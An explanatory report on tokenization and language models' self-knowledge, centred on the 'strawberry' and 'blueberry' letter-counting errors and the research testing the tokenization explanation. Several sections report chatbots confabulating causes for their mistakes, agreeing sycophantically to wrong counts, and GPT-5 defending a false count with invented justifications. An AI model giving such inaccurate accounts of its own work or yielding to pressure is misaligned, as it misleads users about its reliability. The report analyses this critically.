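# What language models know about their own tokenization

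## Tokens, letters and the kinds of self-knowledge at issue

Systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that continue text. A separate, fixed program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text a person types into chunks called tokens. Each token has a number in a list, the vocabulary, and the model receives only these numbers, not the letters. It repeatedly computes which number is likely to come next, and the tokenizer turns the results back into text. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) notes that language models are formally built as probability distributions over strings of tokens, while the people who use them type strings of characters.

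Most tokens are longer than a letter, and language models have made well-known mistakes with single letters and digits, such as miscounting the r's in "strawberry", misspelling rare words and getting long sums wrong. People commonly attribute these mistakes to tokens, and so do the models when asked. A model that gives this explanation may know something about itself, or it may only be repeating what others have written about models. Experiments can help settle which, because tokenization, unlike most of a model's workings, is easy to inspect. Anyone can run a published tokenizer to see how it splits a string, and a researcher can give the model the same word split differently and see whether the mistake goes away.

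### Building a vocabulary, merge by merge

The usual way to build a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (Sato and Sasano, 2026) describes the procedure as starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair in a body of training text. Each merge adds an entry to the vocabulary. The merges are then applied in the same order to split any later text.

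Suppose the training text consists of twelve words: "berry" six times, "merry" three times, "her" twice and "dry" once. The vocabulary starts as the 26 letters, numbered from a = 1 to z = 26. The pair e + r occurs 11 times (six in "berry", three in "merry" and two in "her"), r + y occurs 10 times and r + r 9 times, so e + r merges first and becomes token 27. The algorithm then counts the pairs again.

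| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token | "berry" after the merge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | e + r | 11 | er (27) | b, er, r, y |
| 2 | r + y | 10 | ry (28) | b, er, ry |
| 3 | er + ry | 9 | erry (29) | b, erry |
| 4 | b + erry | 6 | berry (30) | berry |

The training text did not contain the word "strawberry". Applying the four merges to it in order gives s, t, r, a, w, berry, so a model would receive 19, 20, 18, 1, 23, 30. One of the three r's is there as number 18. The other two are inside number 30, but they can't be inferred from the number itself. The plural, "strawberries", contains no "ry", so only the first merge applies and the word becomes eleven tokens, none of which is "berry".

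Real tokenizers work the same way on a larger scale. They usually start from the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text, so any input can become tokens, as the online guide *Tokenization* explains. Before merging, they split the text into chunks, and they never merge across chunks. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lists the chunks for GPT-4o, the OpenAI model in many of the examples below, as runs of letters, runs of one to three digits, runs of punctuation, and whitespace. GPT-4o's vocabulary has 200,019 tokens. According to *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026), none of them extends across a space from one word into the next, though many begin with a space.

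The leading space changes how "strawberry" is tokenized. Brendan Long's LessWrong post *LLMs Can't See Pixels or Characters* (July 2025) lists the token numbers GPT-4o receives when someone asks how many R's are in strawberry: 5299, 1991, 460, 885, 553, 306, 101830, 30. The seventh, 101830, is the whole word together with the space before it. According to one commenter, the same word takes three tokens without the space, and four in capitals with the space. So a user who puts quotation marks around the word, separating it from its space, sends the model different tokens, though the question looks the same to a human reader.

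How a word splits into tokens depends on the tokenizer. For "strawberry", *Tokenization* gives "str", "aw", "berry" for GPT-4, while *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) gives "st", "raw", "berry" as the typical split.

The numbers are arbitrary labels. In the vocabulary of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, Simon Willison found "The" at 464 and " the", with a leading space and a lowercase t, at 262. A model has to learn that the two are related. The network uses each number to look up a row in a table, which has one row for each possible token. In a lecture that Solve It has put into text, Andrej Karpathy uses a toy model with 65 possible tokens, so its table has 65 rows. Each row, called an embedding, is a list of values that training adjusts, and it is the only information about the token that the model has at the input.

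### Where knowledge of spelling comes from

Long initially concluded that a model could answer the strawberry question only by memorizing that token 101830 has three r's. He later withdrew this claim as too strong. A model could memorize any of several things that lead to the right answer, but it cannot look at the letters and count them.

The training text contains plenty about spelling that a model could memorize. People sometimes spell words out with hyphens or spaces, which puts single-letter tokens beside the word's usual token. Typing errors help too. "Strawbery" appears in the same kinds of sentences as "strawberry" but is split into different tokens, and a model that treats the two alike has learned something about what they share. The same goes for capitals. A commenter under Long's post pointed out that computer code is another source. A program may cut "strawberry" after the w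 and "raspberry" after the p and test whether the remainders match, which they do only because both words end in "berry". A model could use such passages to work towards the number of r's in "strawberry", even though none of them states it.

*What do tokens know about their characters* (Kaushal and Mahowald, 2022) gave this idea its fullest early treatment. In its example, GPT-style tokenizers keep "dictionary" as one token when a space precedes it. Without the space, they split it into "d" and "ictionary", the plural into "d", "iction", "aries", and the misspelling "dicionary" into "d", "icion", "ary". The paper roughly estimates that a long word like this, with all its forms and misspellings, has more than 200 different splits in a large collection of text. A model could learn separately that each of these sequences means the same thing, but learning how the tokens are spelled would cover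 all of them at once, including splits it has never encountered, so training rewards learning the spellings.

To test this, they trained simple word-vector models on text in which a share of the words had been randomly split into other valid tokens. A classifier then predicted from each token's vector whether the token contained a given letter. Its score rose from 63.2 with the ordinary splits to 66.0 when 5 per cent of words were split randomly, then fell to 62.3 at 50 per cent. The effect is small, and the models were much simpler than language models. Sims, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *StochasTok*, found similar evidence in language models. They varied the splits during pretraining and report that the models picked up fine details of spelling that ordinary training leaves out.

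A model can also use grammar to guess a word's letters. Kaushal and Mahowald note that about 12 per cent of English words contain a y, but 85 per cent of adverbs do. A model that can recognize an adverb can therefore guess that it contains a y.

The tokenizer itself can also give a model information about letters. Sato and Sasano replaced each occurrence of every letter in their training text with a random letter, so that no word kept a consistent spelling and there was nothing left to learn about English. They then trained a small model on the result. When the tokens were whole words, a classifier trying to recover information about letters from the embeddings scored 50.0 per cent, which is chance. With byte-pair encoding, it scored 58.2 per cent. The toy vocabulary above shows how this can happen. Inside a word, the token "e" never comes directly before the token "r", because merge 1 would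 have joined them. The order of tokens therefore carries a little information about the letters inside them. In a further test with a purpose-built tokenizer, Sato and Sasano removed this information by swapping the tokens at random after tokenization, and the score dropped from 62.4 to 50.1 per cent.

### Where the letters are in the network

A classifier of this kind is called a probe, a small network trained to read one piece of information from a model's internal values. Kaushal and Mahowald trained one for each letter of the alphabet to predict from a token's embedding whether the token contained that letter. Half the tokens in each test set did, so guessing would score about 50. Their main result was a score of 93.7 for GPT-J, the best model they examined, compared with 84.3 for GPT-2.

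These figures are probably too high. Sato and Sasano argue that they are for the letter z alone, and that GPT-J scores 88.0 per cent over the whole alphabet, or 84.0 when tokens with and without the letter are matched for length. Long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so a probe can score better by detecting length. Kaushal and Mahowald's own text supports this reading. It lists J, W, X, Q and Z as the easiest letters, all above 93, and puts the vowels U, A, O and E between 83 and 86, which is inconsistent with an average of 93.7. Even with the corrected figures, GPT-J's embeddings held a good deal of information about letters.

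Spelling a token takes more knowledge than saying whether it contains an r. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) tested whether four open models of around seven billion parameters (the adjustable values of a network) could give a token's letters in order. Each model was shown a few examples, such as "hello : h e l l o", and then spelled single tokens of five letters or more. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4 per cent of its tokens without a mistake, while Amber, the weakest, spelled 58.9 per cent. All four got the first letter right more than 94 per cent of the time and were less accurate further into the word.

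Hiraoka and Inui then probed for each letter by position. From the embedding alone, the probe identified the first letter correctly in over 80 per cent of cases for three of the four models. Its accuracy fell steadily for later letters, well below what the same models achieved when they actually spelled. The rest of the spelling must therefore come from further up the stack of layers through which a language model passes its values. Hiraoka and Inui repeated the probe at every layer, using the model's state just before it wrote the letter in question. In most of the models, accuracy dipped in the lower or middle layers and then jumped. In Llama 3 8B, the jump came a little under halfway up. High accuracy near the top is expected, since the model is about to produce the letter from that state. But the lateness of the jump indicates that a model assembles most of a spelling as it writes, one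 letter at a time.

This fits a gap that researchers had already measured by testing models' behavior. *CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) tested open models of 7 to 132 billion parameters on matching pairs of tasks, one about words in a sentence and the other about letters in a word, so misunderstanding the instruction could not explain a failure only on letters. The tests used the thousand most frequent words, which should be the easy ones. The models spelled words out very well, but they were far worse at telling whether a word contained a certain letter than whether a sentence contained a certain word. When asked to insert an element after every occurrence of another, Command R+ scored 72.8 percentage points lower with letters than with words.

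Those models date from 2024, and newer ones do better. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the leading chatbots answered the strawberry question correctly when asked directly, though slight variations could still cause errors. Researchers disagree about how much of the trouble with counting comes from tokens. But CUTE established that reciting a spelling and using it are separate abilities in the models it tested, so a model that can spell a word may still be unable to say whether it has an r in it, as a person could.

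### How the skill appears during training

In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) used a controlled experiment to study how models develop letter skills. They trained small models, with 10 million parameters in the basic version, on 19 text-editing tasks. Seven tasks dealt with whole words and twelve with letters, for instance deleting every r or writing a sentence backwards. The "words" were random strings of four, six or eight letters, and each was a single token.

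The models learned the word tasks easily. On the letter tasks, accuracy stayed near zero for a long time and then rose abruptly, and the rise came later when the vocabulary was larger or the tokens were longer. With a vocabulary of 8,192 and four-letter tokens, the 10-million-parameter model had not improved abruptly after 750,000 training steps. A 45-million-parameter model did so at 180,000 steps and a 150-million-parameter model at 81,000. Doubling the vocabulary delayed the rise to 260,000 and 110,000 steps, respectively. When Cosma and colleagues added a small module that gave the model access to each token's letters, accuracy rose within 110,000 steps even in the smallest model, and vocabulary size mattered far less.

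Their explanation uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells about another. For the context X in which a word stands and the spelling C of that word, it is

I(X; C) = E[ log ( p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c)) ) ],

where E stands for the average over the text. They argue that this value is close to zero in ordinary writing, because nobody bothers to mention the letters of a word that the reader can see. Taken literally that cannot be right. If each word has exactly one spelling, as they assume, the context tells exactly as much about the spelling as about the word, and predicting words from context is what language models are good at. The informal version holds up better: ordinary text rarely sets a token beside its own letters, so a model has few chances to connect the two.

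Models probably pick up traces of spelling early and gradually but learn to use them reliably only late in training. This would explain why Sato and Sasano's results seem to contradict those of Cosma and colleagues. Sato and Sasano's probe for letter information in a small model scored 61.4 per cent at the earliest checkpoint they examined and rose steadily to 66.7 per cent by the end of training. A probe can detect partial traces, whereas Cosma and colleagues counted an answer only if every character was correct, and that kind of scoring can make slow progress look like a sudden jump. Cosma and colleagues also used random strings, which had no typing errors, plurals or adverb endings for a model to learn from.

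### Five abilities

So far, this report has covered what models know about words, which is different from what they know about themselves. A model might spell "strawberry" correctly without knowing that it has trouble with letters, or explain tokens fluently and then miscount the letters in a word. People who say that a model "knows about its tokenization" may mean any of five abilities, and each needs its own test.

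1. Stating that language models use tokens. This is a general fact, in the same class as the boiling point of water, and a model can have it right without applying it to anything.
2. Knowing how its own tokenizer splits a given string, for example that "strawberry" is one token after a space and three without it. One checks the answer by running the tokenizer.
3. Expecting an error. Here the model gives a forecast before it answers, a self-prediction, and the test is whether the forecasts match the results over many questions. A model that announces doubt about every question has shown nothing.
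4. Choosing a method that avoids the error, such as writing the letters out one by one or running a line of code. This shows in what the model does, and it need not say anything about itself.
5. Naming the cause afterwards. An account of this kind is an attribution, and to check it one has to change the supposed cause and see whether the error changes too.

The discussion under Long's post has a small example of the difference between being able to spell a word and expecting to make mistakes about its letters. One commenter told GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old model, to write "strawberry" one letter per line and keep a running tally of the r's. It arrived at three, although it put the first mark of the tally beside the a. Another commenter said that even quite small models can do this when told to, but would not choose the method unprompted because they do not expect the question to be hard.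 On that account, the model could spell and count but did not expect to make an error. This is one transcript and one forum comment, so it illustrates the distinction but proves little about models in general.

Using a good method is also little evidence that a model expects to make mistakes. Developers can train a model in the useful habit of spelling out every word before counting its letters, and it will then do so for "cat" as readily as for "strawberry".

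### Where a self-report can come from

A model's statements about its own workings, abilities or mistakes can have several origins, and readers often cannot tell which from the words alone.

The most obvious source is the training text. The web has many explanations of why chatbots miscount letters, and a model can repeat them. A repeated explanation may be true of the model that gives it, or only of an older one that people were writing about at the time. For example, *Tokenization* reports that GPT-4 splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". If a model gives this split as its own, it may be wrong about its own tokenizer.

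A model's statements about itself can also come from fine-tuning, the further training on chosen examples that turns a raw model into an assistant. A developer can use it to teach a model to give its name, or to warn that it is unreliable at counting. The warning may have been accurate when someone wrote it, but it will not be updated automatically if the model improves. The system prompt, the instructions that the developer places before the user's first message, can have the same effect without any training. Anyone able to remove the instruction can easily test for this by checking whether the statement, or the careful behaviour, disappears too.

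A model can also draw inferences about itself from the conversation, which includes its own earlier answers. If it wrote "two" and the user replies "are you sure?", it has good grounds to suspect a mistake, and if it has also learned that language models use tokens, it can offer that as an explanation. Any careful reader of the exchange could reason the same way. One test is therefore to give the transcript to a different model. If that model diagnoses the error equally well, the first model's diagnosis is no evidence that it had special access to itself.

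All four of these routes can lead to a false account of what the model did. A plausible, fluent account that does not match the process behind the answer is usually called confabulation, a term borrowed from the study of patients who sincerely explain actions whose causes they do not know. The term applies whichever route produced the account, and it does not imply an intention to deceive.

The remaining kind of self-knowledge is introspection, in the sense of a self-report that depends causally on the internal state it describes. The report has to change when the state changes, even if the visible text and everything else the model could reason from stay the same. A correct report isn't necessarily introspective, since the model may have recalled a correct description. Tokens allow an unusually clean test, because an experimenter can feed a model the word "strawberry" as one token, as three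 or as ten single letters without changing the text a human reads. The model never receives the letters inside token 101830, but it does receive the split, since one token arrives as one embedding and ten tokens arrive as ten. A model that could report on its own input should therefore describe the three versions differently.

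## The r's in "strawberry": is tokenization the right explanation?

In the summer of 2024, people began posting conversations in which they asked ChatGPT how many r's are in "strawberry" and it answered "two" instead of three. OpenAI's developer forum had a bug report about the error, *Incorrect count of 'r' characters in the word "strawberry"*, and a user there, w_c_online, reproduced it on 19 June 2024. In December 2025, *GPT-5.2 still counts two r's in strawberry* (Gülen, 2025) reported the same error in a much newer model.

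Many users then argued with the chatbot, and some asked it what had gone wrong. Their transcripts record the models' explanations. Researchers have since tested the explanation people usually give, tokenization.

### What the models said

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of these answers. People posted the conversations they found funny or maddening, often without saying which model version they had used, so the transcripts show what kinds of answer occur but not how often.

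In several of them, the model admits no error. Legoktm's blog post *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (10 August 2024) discusses a conversation in which ChatGPT said it was sure of its answer. When the user had it count the r's in "straw" and "berry" separately, it found one and two, added them to get three, and concluded that the combined word still had only two. *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes an exchange that Kit Eaton published in *Inc.* on 28 August. Eaton spelled out the word, counting three r's along the way, and ChatGPT treated this as a joke in which Eaton had "cleverly split up the word". Another Language Log post, *The cosmic jam from whence it came* (September 2024), reproduces a reply that correctly places the r's at positions 3, 8 and 9 but gives the total as 2. The post acknowledges that some of these replies may be fake.

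Other models' answers attributed the error to carelessness. One user of the OpenAI forum told GPT-4o to spell the word and keep a running count. It reached three, rejected the result because it did not match the expected two, and accepted it only when the user told it to check again. When the user asked whether bad training data was to blame, GPT-4o replied that training data had nothing to do with it and that it had made "a human-like error" by recalling or assuming a number without counting the letters. Another user in the thread asked ChatGPT to speculate about the cause. It listed a mental shortcut, confusion with similar words such as "star" or "berry", an overlooked repeated letter, and "Human Error in Manual Count". The user complained that every item presupposed a living person.

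Google's Gemini gave a shorter answer of the same kind. When a Language Log reader told it in September 2024 that "strawberry" had three r's, it replied that it "must have missed one". According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple how many rs*, GPT-5.5 later got "strawberry" right but miscounted "cranberry", and similarly attributed the mistake to a "counting error". In *Ask ChatGPT how many r's are in the word strawberry*, an undated thread on the Straight Dope message board, ChatGPT recounted after the user objected and apologized without naming a cause.

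In these transcripts, no model mentions tokens or says that it misread the question. People supplied both explanations. On the OpenAI forum, one user blamed tokenization, and another suggested that the question sounds like a request for help with spelling, where the doubt is whether "berry" has one r or two. A commenter called PeterB also made the spelling argument under Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* in December 2024, saying that a person would answer "two" because nobody needs help with the r in "straw". This might explain the first answer, but it can't explain why ChatGPT told Eaton that there were two r's even "when counting the actual letters".

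When a model admits a mistake, it may only be agreeing with the user, so the admission is weak evidence that it knows anything about itself. A Language Log reader found that GPT-3.5 started from one r and would agree to higher numbers, up to seven, as long as the reader went up by one each time. The novelist John Scalzi reported that he argued a chatbot into the right number, but it went back to the wrong one when he repeated the question in the same conversation.

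### The case for tokenization

A commenter called Yuval, who had grown tired of seeing Language Log treat the error as a mystery, gives the fullest statement of the token explanation in these discussions. "Tokenization is the root cause of this pathology", he wrote under the December post. On his account, the model continues text rather than counting, so if training has not taught it how many r's a word has, it produces a number that sounds right. It also can't split the word up again to examine it, although it can sometimes call a separate program that does.

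Two findings support him. The models tested in CUTE handled whole words far better than letters, and Cosma and colleagues' models learned letter tasks much sooner when they had direct access to the letters.

A reader commenting on the December post found that ChatGPT now correctly answered "How many instances of the letter R are there in the word 'strawberry'?" but still said "two" when asked "How many Rs are in strawberry?" Only the first question puts the word in quotation marks. If the model was GPT-4o, its tokenizer would have split the quoted word into three tokens and left the unquoted word as one, so the model was right when the word was split. But the questions also differ in wording, so the comparison can't show whether tokenization made the difference.

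The most specific version of the tokenization explanation predicts the answer "two", but it also predicts a mistake that the ChatGPT in Legoktm's post did not make. Suppose that "berry" is a token and the model has learned that it contains an r, but not how many. The model would count one r in "berry" and one in the rest of "strawberry". It should also count only one r in "berry" by itself, but ChatGPT counted two.

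One transcript is weak evidence, but the tokenization explanation makes predictions that researchers can test on thousands of words. If tokens hide the letters, a model should be poor at identifying the letters in a word, its errors should depend on how the tokenizer splits the word, and it should count letters more accurately when it receives the word as single letters.

### Whether the split predicts the error

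Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, tested the first two predictions on 10,000 words and eight models: five open models from Meta and Mistral, Google's Gemma 2 9B, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. For each word, the model had to list every letter with its count and write nothing else. One wrong count made the whole word wrong. The model could not write out intermediate steps, because each letter appears in the list only once and the model had to give the number of r's when it reached the first one. GPT-4o got 17 per cent of the words wrong, and most of the other models failed on more than half. The prompt used "strawberry", with the correct counts, as its example, so the experiment could not test that word.

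Fu and colleagues then compared the errors with properties of the words using rank correlation, which is 0 if errors are unrelated to a property and 1 if they always rise with it.

| Property of the word | Correlation with errors, range over eight models | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How common the word is | −0.05 to 0.02 | −0.05 |
| How common its tokens are | −0.15 to −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Number of tokens | 0.14 to 0.30 | 0.19 |
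| Number of letters | 0.40 to 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Repeated letters (all letters minus distinct letters) | 0.45 to 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Repeated letters, only those that occur in more than one token | 0.37 to 0.62 | 0.44 |

Repeated letters matter most. "Strawberry" has ten letters, eight of them distinct, so it scores 2 for repetition. The number of tokens matters much less, and Fu and colleagues conclude that tokenization is not the fundamental problem.

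Token count is a poor test of the explanation, though. Ten letters should be harder to identify from one token than from five, so among words of equal length, those with more tokens should have fewer errors. In the table, words with more tokens have more errors, probably because longer words tend to have more of both. These correlations don't control for length, so they can't isolate the effect of how a word is split.

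A better test in the same paper looks only at letters that occur exactly twice in a word. Sometimes both copies are in the same token, as in "berry", and sometimes they are in different tokens. If models knew which letters a token contains but not how many of each, they should do worse when both copies share a token. The error rates were similar, which is evidence against that explanation. Tokenization could still make both cases harder than they would be for a model that reads letters.

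The models were also good at identifying which letters a word contains, rarely listing one that was absent, and they seldom miscounted a letter that occurred once. Errors rose steeply when a letter occurred more than once, and for letters that occurred two or three times, most wrong answers were too low. Answering "two" for the r's in "strawberry" fits this pattern. Fu and colleagues suggest that models may lean towards 0 and 1 because most letters in most words occur no more than once. That would be a guessing habit, which a model could learn with or without tokens.

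In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) ran a much larger test on seven models, using strings of four to ten letters sampled evenly by length. They asked how many times a letter occurs, how many distinct letters there are, and where a letter first or last occurs. The models had to answer with only a number. The correlations below are between a property and correct answers, so a negative value means the model did worse as the property increased.

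| Task | Average accuracy, seven models | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o: number of tokens | GPT-4o: length of the token that holds the letter | GPT-4o: size of the correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count a letter | 77.3% | 89.5% | 0.01 | n/a | −0.34 |
| Count distinct letters | 48.0% | 65.5% | −0.11 | n/a | −0.10 |
| Find the first occurrence | 43.6% | 64.7% | 0.06 | −0.25 | −0.17 |
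| Find the last occurrence | 32.4% | 63.1% | 0.02 | −0.26 | −0.13 |

On questions like the strawberry one, GPT-4o's accuracy was unrelated to the number of tokens and fell as the true count rose, as in Fu and colleagues' results. The average number of letters per token, which is closer to what the tokenization explanation is about, predicted accuracy slightly better, at −0.08. Different models also got almost entirely different words wrong, so there does not seem to be a common set of words whose letters are hard to count.

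GPT-4o was, however, less accurate at locating a letter when the letter was inside a long token, and token length predicted its errors on these tasks better than any other property Uzan and Pinter measured. This agrees with Hiraoka and Inui's finding that a token's embedding holds less information about letters further into the word. But the effect is small. The correlation was −0.26, which accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in GPT-4o's answers, and the effect was close to zero in Mistral 7B, the weakest model in the test.

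So the way a word is split into tokens measurably affects where a model locates a letter, but hardly affects how many it counts. Both studies compared only words that the models received as tokens, so neither could show how well the same models would have counted without tokenization.

### Giving the model single letters

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested the tokenization explanation by taking the tokens away. They used 500 English words and four tasks: count a given letter, say whether a string is part of the word, count all the letters, and count the distinct letters. With ordinary tokens, GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly 82.4 per cent of the time, and eight open models scored between 27.2 and 60.8 per cent.

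Xu and Ma then made the tokenizer split the word in question into single letters, while the rest of the prompt kept its usual tokens. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell, though it should have risen if the models had failed because they couldn't see the letters. Xu and Ma also tried putting dashes, spaces and commas between the letters, as well as ten ways of altering the word itself, such as deleting, swapping or shuffling letters. None of these helped every model. Xu and Ma concluded that the token explanation is wrong.

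Uzan and Pinter object to tests of this kind because extra characters add noise, lengthen the input and make it less like the training data. Forcing single-letter tokens avoids the extra characters, but the input is still unfamiliar. The model learned about strawberries, and about how to answer questions, from text in which "strawberry" was nearly always one token or a few, so it has seldom had to process the word as ten separate letters. Its failure on single-letter input is therefore weak evidence of how a model trained on letters would do.

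Xu and Ma partly answer this. They gave the models film reviews and other short texts split into single letters and asked whether the writer's opinion was favourable or what emotion the text expressed. Accuracy dropped only a little and stayed far above chance, so the models could evidently read text split this way. But a model can miss much of a review and still tell that the reviewer hated the film, while a letter count has to be exact.

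To settle the matter, someone would have to train two large models in the same way, one on letters and one on tokens, and compare how they count. Cosma and colleagues' work with small models comes closest, and it suggests that models learn letter skills more slowly from tokens. That is compatible with Xu and Ma's result, because tokens can be part of why a model never learned to count letters reliably even if removing them when the question is asked is too late to help.

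Xu and Ma compared several ways of getting a model to work through the problem before answering, including chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps. All of them improved accuracy on all four tasks, and GPT-4o came close to 100 per cent. Some models did considerably worse when they had to answer with only a number than when they could answer freely.

This result could also support the token explanation, because a model that spells a word out gets around the tokenizer by putting single-letter tokens in its own context. But writing the letters out also gives the model a place to keep a running count. Forcing single-letter tokens supplies the letters without the running count, and it didn't help. The written steps therefore seem to matter more than the letters, though Xu and Ma couldn't test the steps without letters, since there would be nothing to count.

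Their training experiment supports the same conclusion. They trained Llama 3 on letter-counting questions with worked solutions, and its accuracy rose from 34.6 to 70.4 per cent with no change to its tokenizer. The gain did not carry over to related tasks. Its accuracy at counting distinct letters fell from 57.8 to 35.0 per cent, so it had learned a procedure for one kind of question rather than a general skill with letters.

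These results make part of GPT-4o's explanation on the OpenAI forum more plausible. The phrase "human-like error" sounds like confabulation, and the claim that training data played no part is unsupported. But the explanation also included the statement that GPT-4o had recalled or assumed a number without counting. Most of the errors went away when Xu and Ma made models count step by step, but the errors stayed when they removed the tokens. On that evidence, "I didn't count" explains the mistake better than "I see tokens, not letters". GPT-4o could have produced that explanation without observing anything about itself, since it had just counted to three, letter by letter, in the same conversation.

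### The count inside the network

If models fail at counting because they don't have the letters, the correct count should also be missing from their internal values. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The prompts were sentences such as "The number of p's in apple is", and the model's most probable next token was taken as its answer. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33 per cent.

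The models barely beat that. Versions not trained as assistants scored close to 33 per cent, and most of the assistant versions scored about 40. Their answers also depended little on the word. The Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" to nearly everything, and Llama 3.2 3B spread its answers evenly.

Datta and colleagues trained a probe for each letter to predict how many times that letter appears in a word, then tested the probes on words that weren't in the training data. At the last token of the word, the probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time at most layers in all the models. In Qwen 2.5 3B, a probe for single tokens scored above 90 per cent in the early layers, while one at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, stayed below 80 per cent. Probes could recover the count even when the model went on to give the wrong answer.

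Word length may have inflated these scores, because words with more r's tend to be longer. It did so in Kaushal and Mahowald's study, but only by a few points, and a similar effect here would account for only a small part of the 80 per cent.

To find out where the count gets lost, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that turns the values at an intermediate layer directly into next-token probabilities, as if the remaining layers did not exist. At each layer they computed

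Δp = P(answer the model finally gave) − P(correct answer).

The gap appeared mainly in the last two layers. The final layer raised the probability of the model's top answer by an average of about 30 percentage points in Qwen 2.5 3B and about 7 in Llama 3.2 3B. Datta and colleagues traced most of the effect to a few components, which they describe as suppressing a correct answer the model has already computed.

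The measurements don't fully support that description. The analysis used about 100 examples, all of them cases where the model got the answer wrong, so the gap was bound to be positive by the end. A growing gap can also mean that the wrong answer became more probable while the correct one never had much support. The experiment shows that the wrong answer takes over late, while a probe can still read the right count, but not that the model had settled on the right answer before then. When the researchers copied internal values from one prompt into another, they found no component that reliably carries the count from the word to the end of the prompt. The count may not get there in a usable form.

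These results may not apply to ChatGPT, because a model that answers "1" to everything isn't making the same mistake as one that says "two" for "strawberry" and counts most letters correctly. Small models can score higher on other tests, but this may not mean they count better. Mistral 7B scored 71.7 per cent on letter counting in CharBench, where the answers were not balanced in this way, and its accuracy dropped sharply as the true count went up, as one would expect from a model that mostly answers "1". Datta and colleagues also allowed only a single step, with no room for working, and they acknowledge that much larger models may behave differently. For small open models, though, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that tokenization hides the letters, because the models contained the information and did not use it.

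### How much "tokenization" explains

Mark Liberman, who writes for Language Log, was not satisfied with Yuval's explanation. In December 2024 he had asked ChatGPT for the number of e's in the first sentence of the Declaration of Independence. The correct answer is 50. ChatGPT went through the sentence word by word, left some words out, miscounted others (it found three e's in "becomes" and one in "necessary") and gave a total of 56, although its figures added up to 55. When Liberman asked again, it wrote a short program and got 50. He could accept that tokens had something to do with the miscounted words, but he didn't see how they explained the missing words or the faulty addition, and he wondered why the model didn't use the program the first time.

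Later that month he tried Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and described the results in Language Log's *Grok (mis-)counting letters again* (2024). Grok's count of the letter h in the same sentence was far off, and it also miscounted whole words. It found too few instances of "the", which occurs nine times, and too many of "of", which occurs five times. Both words are so common that they are almost certainly single tokens in Grok's vocabulary, so counting them shouldn't require identifying the letters inside a token. Liberman asked whether the cause was tokenization or a habit of making up plausible answers, and Yuval replied that it was both.

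"Both" is probably right, but it gives up the claim that tokenization is the root cause, and it makes the explanation hard to test, because one can then blame tokenization for almost any wrong answer that involves text. In August 2024, a Language Log reader noted that the chatbot got "raspberry" right while failing on "strawberry". In December 2025, Gülen reported that ChatGPT found only two r's in "raspberry" as well, and attributed this to the word dividing into tokens much like those of "strawberry". If similar tokens explain why both words fail, something else has to explain why the chatbot earlier got one right and the other wrong.

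When a model explains a wrong answer by saying "I see tokens, not letters," it describes its input correctly, but the description is just as true when the model answers correctly, so it can't by itself explain why one answer was wrong and another was not. If "not letters" means that the model has no information about letters, the claim is false for the models that researchers have examined. If it means that tokens make tasks involving letters harder to learn, the claim is plausible and the small-scale experiments support it, but a model could know this about its own training only from reading about it.

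An explanation of a particular mistake would have to be more specific. For example, it could claim that the model's tokenizer keeps "berry" in one piece and that the model would have found the third r if the word had been split between the two r's. Anyone with access to the tokenizer could check the first part of that claim, and with an open model they could check the second part too. None of the models' answers in these transcripts included a claim like this.

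## The b's in "blueberry": GPT-5 defends a wrong count

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything" (Keegan 2025, *GPT-5*). People on the social network Bluesky responded by asking it to count letters. Kieran Healy, a sociologist at Duke University, asked how many times the letter b appears in "blueberry", and GPT-5 answered three instead of two.

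### What GPT-5 told Healy

Healy objected, but GPT-5 stuck to its answer through several rounds. He published screenshots of the exchange, with captions that present GPT-5 as a scholar outlining a thesis and defending it against criticism. He also noted the confident tone of the replies, which included "Yep", "Nope", "Exactly" and "Let's slow it down".

*ChatGP-5 Really Insists That There Are Three B's in the Word Blueberry* (2025) reports that GPT-5 defended its count by placing the b's at positions 1, 5 and 7. The first two are right, but the seventh letter is an r. GPT-5 also described a "double-b moment" in the middle of the word, which it said made the word feel "extra bouncy". "Blueberry" has no double b, and the two descriptions contradict each other, since letters at positions 5 and 7 are not side by side. The only double letter is the pair of r's at positions 7 and 8. GPT-5 may have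 mistaken the double r for a double b, but nobody seems to have tested this. In the same conversation, it spelled the word correctly, with two b's.

All of these justifications are about the word. GPT-5 did say that the middle of "blueberry" "almost trips you up", but it presented this as a quirk of the spelling that it had handled. None of the replies that Healy or the press quoted mentions tokens, a weakness at counting or the possibility of a mistake. In some of the strawberry transcripts, the chatbot offered a vague cause after conceding the error, but GPT-5 conceded no error in the quoted replies and so gave no cause for one.

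Results varied among other users that week. The journalist Peter Thal Larsen also got three b's and the same insistence, while one of Healy's students got the right answer. When another user told GPT-5 that the answer was two, it agreed at once and said it had misspoken. The conversation with Healy could therefore have gone differently, and GPT-5's insistence in it is weak evidence of how confident the model was in general.

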